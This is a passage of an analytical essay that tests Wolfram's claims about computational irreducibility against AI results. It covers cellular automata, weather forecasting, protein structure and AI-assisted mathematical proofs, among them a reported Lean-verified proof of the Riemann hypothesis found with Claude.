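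A small change fixed this. When the network could examine two neighbouring frames together, it could match each arrangement with its result, and it got 99.7% of the full predictions right. The automata were as complicated as before, so a prediction that is roughly right but wrong in detail can be a sign of poor design rather than irreducibility.

### Rules and shortcuts

The most accurate networks in these studies predict one step at a time, so the computation they need still grows with the number of steps. A transformer that continues rule 110 perfectly in this way has learned to simulate the rule without finding a shortcut, which irreducibility would not prevent.

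A shortcut would let a network predict later states of a system without a matching increase in computation. Guo and Liu came closest to testing this, using diffusion models to compare moving billiard balls with the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. They tried two ways of turning noise into frames. One method refined all eight future frames together, while the other finished each frame before starting the next. Both methods called the same network the same number of times.

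For billiards, the two methods got 99.2% and 100% of predictions completely right. A ball's current position and velocity are enough to work out where it will be several frames later, so the model can jump ahead. For Life, the model succeeded only 42.2% of the time when it refined the frames together, compared with 99.9% when it finished them in order. The ordered method still got 99.1% right when each frame was two Life steps after the last, but both methods usually failed with four steps per frame.

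This is what one would expect if Life has no easy shortcut, but it doesn't prove that none exists. If a network could predict 1,000 steps of rule 30 with as little computation as ten, that would be strong evidence of a shortcut, which researchers could try to extract. A failure shows only that one design, trained one way, didn't find a shortcut. Researchers could learn more from such failures by training the same networks on rules 90 and 30 and measuring how much computation each rule requires as the number of steps grows.

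## What AI has since done in weather, proteins and mathematics

Wolfram's essay also makes predictions about real scientific problems. By December 2026, there were results in weather forecasting, protein science and mathematics to compare with his predictions.

### Weather

Wolfram describes two ways to forecast the weather. Forecasters can solve the equations of fluid flow numerically, or a network can learn typical weather patterns and patch them together. He expected the network to work only for quantities that happen to be reducible. If "will it rain tomorrow?" is not one of them, he wrote, forecasters have to compute the answer explicitly, which might take an impractical amount of computation.

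Neural networks were already forecasting the weather well when the essay appeared. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures covering different quantities, heights and lead times. In June 2025 the company publicly released a model built for tropical cyclones.

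These models forecast in steps. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. A conventional model covers each six hours in many steps of a few minutes each, and GraphCast replaces those steps with one pass through a neural network. The cyclone model comes from the same line of research.

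The reduction in computation is very large, but the work still grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, unlike with the shortcut for rule 90. The reduction is also weak evidence about whether the atmosphere is irreducible, because modellers choose the short steps of a conventional model, and these are not steps the atmosphere itself takes. Better accuracy doesn't measure reducibility either, because a network trained on past weather can learn to correct for processes, such as cloud formation, that the usual equations represent poorly.

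Wolfram expected AI's success to depend on which quantity it was predicting, and cyclones show why it might. Large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path, while its strength also depends on small-scale processes near its core. But Wolfram did not say in advance which aspects of the weather would be predictable.

### Proteins

Wolfram suspected that networks predict a protein's shape mostly by matching pieces of it to known proteins and joining them together, though they had probably also found some previously unknown regularities. In the examples he shows, the predictions agree well with experiments for simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones. All of these proteins resembled ones in the training data. For very different proteins, such as random sequences of amino acids, he thought the network would probably fail to predict any surprising features of their shapes.

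Two studies from 2025 tested predictors on unfamiliar cases, mainly on how small molecules attach to proteins, which matters for drug design. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four leading models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. The models did much worse on structures unlike those in the training data, and the researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised how molecules attach.

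Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested models on altered proteins in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. In an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, they substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, for those that hold ATP in place. The models still predicted that ATP would sit in the same spot.

Both results support Wolfram's expectation about unfamiliar cases, but the second is poor evidence for irreducibility. A chemist could tell without a long computation that the altered enzyme could no longer bind the molecule, so the models had failed to learn something fairly easy to predict.

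Designing proteins is a different task, because a model can be useful even if, say, only one in ten of its designs binds its target.

A predictor with a success rate this low would be of little use, but the same rate could be good enough for design, because a laboratory could test the candidates and find the one that works. Wolfram expected AI to help with this kind of work, where a rough method picks out candidates and a more exact one checks them. Even frequent success at design would not test his doubt about random sequences, since designers choose sequences they expect to work.

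### Mathematics

Wolfram treats a proof as a path through a multiway system, from axioms to a theorem. He argues that there may be no shortcut that avoids following all the branches, which he calls multicomputational irreducibility. People choose competition problems to be hard but not too hard. Research problems have no such limit on their difficulty, so he expected irreducibility to make it "hard for AI to help too much" with them.

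This forecast held for about two years, until OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. A resolution of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

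The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1. A standard method extends the function to other values of *s*. It is known to be zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size differs from its expected value, and this difference would be as small as possible if those other zeros all lay on the line.

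On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Certain weighted sums over prime powers, with their expected size subtracted, are at most *x*^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds for every *x* in windows from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large *Y*.
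2. A zero to the right of the line would contradict this bound, so there are none.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The bound in the first stage is the hard part. It is based on Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, where the objects behave like polynomials instead of whole numbers. That proof uses functions that vanish to a high order at many points. There is no obvious equivalent of these functions for whole numbers, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number.

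Alpöge had an idea for combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding real problem. Claude then proposed getting the same effect from a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, which are a known way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His rough timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement.

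He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem was identical to the statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

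On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks and proves the same five theorems, which also cover a family of related functions. The length of the first proof found is therefore a poor guide to how much work a theorem irreducibly requires.

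Another prize problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI proved in September that they can, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Its agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research, according to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*

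OpenAI's result left open the case with no outside force on the fluid, which many mathematicians regard as the real problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page proof of blow-up in this case on 20 November. The proof depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released when Faisal (2026) wrote *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* the next day.

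Buckmaster and Alpöge had already used language models to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on it for several years. Tao (2026) describes it as repeatedly adding small, fast-varying corrections to a flow, while the slower parts of the flow amplify them exponentially. After a year of mostly slow progress, they obtained the result on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later.

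A model working this way reasons in steps and can write and run code, and Lean rejects any invalid step in a formal proof. The model can try many unreliable ideas because a mistake wastes time but cannot end up in the finished proof. This resembles the mix of AI and formal computation that Wolfram recommended in 2024, although he had his own company's language in mind. He followed that advice in February 2026 with *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*.

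Wolfram's forecast fails despite the resemblance. He made it immediately after describing his own combined system, in which a network chose among moves that a program had identified as legal. He expected irreducibility to make that method fail at the research frontier too. The method would have failed if finding the proof had meant following every branch from the axioms, but Alpöge and Claude started from an analogy with a solved problem and used a large body of existing theory.

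How much credit AI deserves is a separate question. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that the proof needed extensive human guidance and argues that current AI could not have found it alone. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) suggests that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in using AI and access to better models. The forecast was about how much AI could help, so neither point makes it correct.

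Like Wolfram, many others underestimated AI here. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

Wolfram's concern about explanation has held up better. Alpöge admits he released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein's working guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although Lean had checked the whole argument. However, number theorists already use theta lifts and the proof's other main tools, which gives people somewhere to start.

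Wolfram responded to the run of AI results on 28 September, after the Navier–Stokes proof but before the Riemann one. He compared the excitement to the launch of Mathematica in 1988, when some people also said that computers would make mathematics pointless. The software took over tasks such as symbolic integration, and mathematicians moved on to other work. He now finds AI most useful for searching the mathematical literature by theme, and he credits it with combining results from millions of papers in surprising ways. But he argues that great mathematics is defined above all by its choice of questions.

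The Riemann proof is compatible with this view, since a person posed the question in 1859. But the view differs from Wolfram's 2024 claim about research, when he expected AI to have trouble finding the proofs no matter who chose the theorems.

### Choosing what to study

The essay contains an earlier version of the claim about questions. Wolfram argued that a network trained on existing papers would look for "more of the same", and he thought it unlikely that AI would create new conceptual frameworks. He expected it to find gaps in the literature and analogies between fields, however. He also argued that what counts as interesting depends on the choices people make as a civilisation.

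No experiment could refute that last point, because it follows from what Wolfram means by "interesting". It also applies to human scientists, who cannot decide on their own what everyone else will care about. A more useful question is whether AI can recognise and produce ideas that experts value.

The Riemann proof is some evidence that it can produce them. Williams quotes Tao, who explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If they were right, Claude helped supply one of these. Claude's proposal about theta lifts looks more like a new connection than a new framework, and Wolfram thought AI could find new connections. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

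People also still choose most of the famous problems that AI attempts. Alpöge praises the "good taste" of the people at OpenAI involved in its mathematical results, and says some of their choices helped him see what was possible. The mathematician Ken Ono, interviewed for the research group Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, says he doesn't think he can ask a question that AI could not place in a particular area of mathematics. Placing questions this way shows an impressive command of existing knowledge, but it is a different skill from choosing which question to ask next.

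### The problem of scoring

It is hard to say what result would count against Wolfram's larger thesis. He writes that if his network had solved the three-body problem at once, it would have demonstrated reducibility, yet he counted its failure as evidence of irreducibility. His thesis also allows for infinitely many pockets of reducibility, so he can accept any success by AI as the discovery of another one.

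A claim that a particular system is irreducible can still be disproved, for example by finding a fast way to compute rule 30. But a good hurricane forecast cannot disprove the claim that neural networks succeed where the weather is reducible, unless someone has an independent way to tell which parts of the weather are reducible.

Wolfram's forecast about research mathematics is easier to score because he named the field and the expected difficulty in advance. One could object that the solved problems that AI companies publicise may simply be the ones that are easy for AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test long before AI solved it.

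A defender of the thesis can reply that the hypothesis must have been in a pocket of reducibility. Perhaps it was, but nobody had identified that pocket beforehand. If even the most famous open problem in mathematics can be in one, irreducibility gives little guidance about which problems AI will solve next. Wolfram's doubt about random proteins is more useful because researchers could test it by recording a network's predictions for such proteins and then measuring the structures of those that fold.
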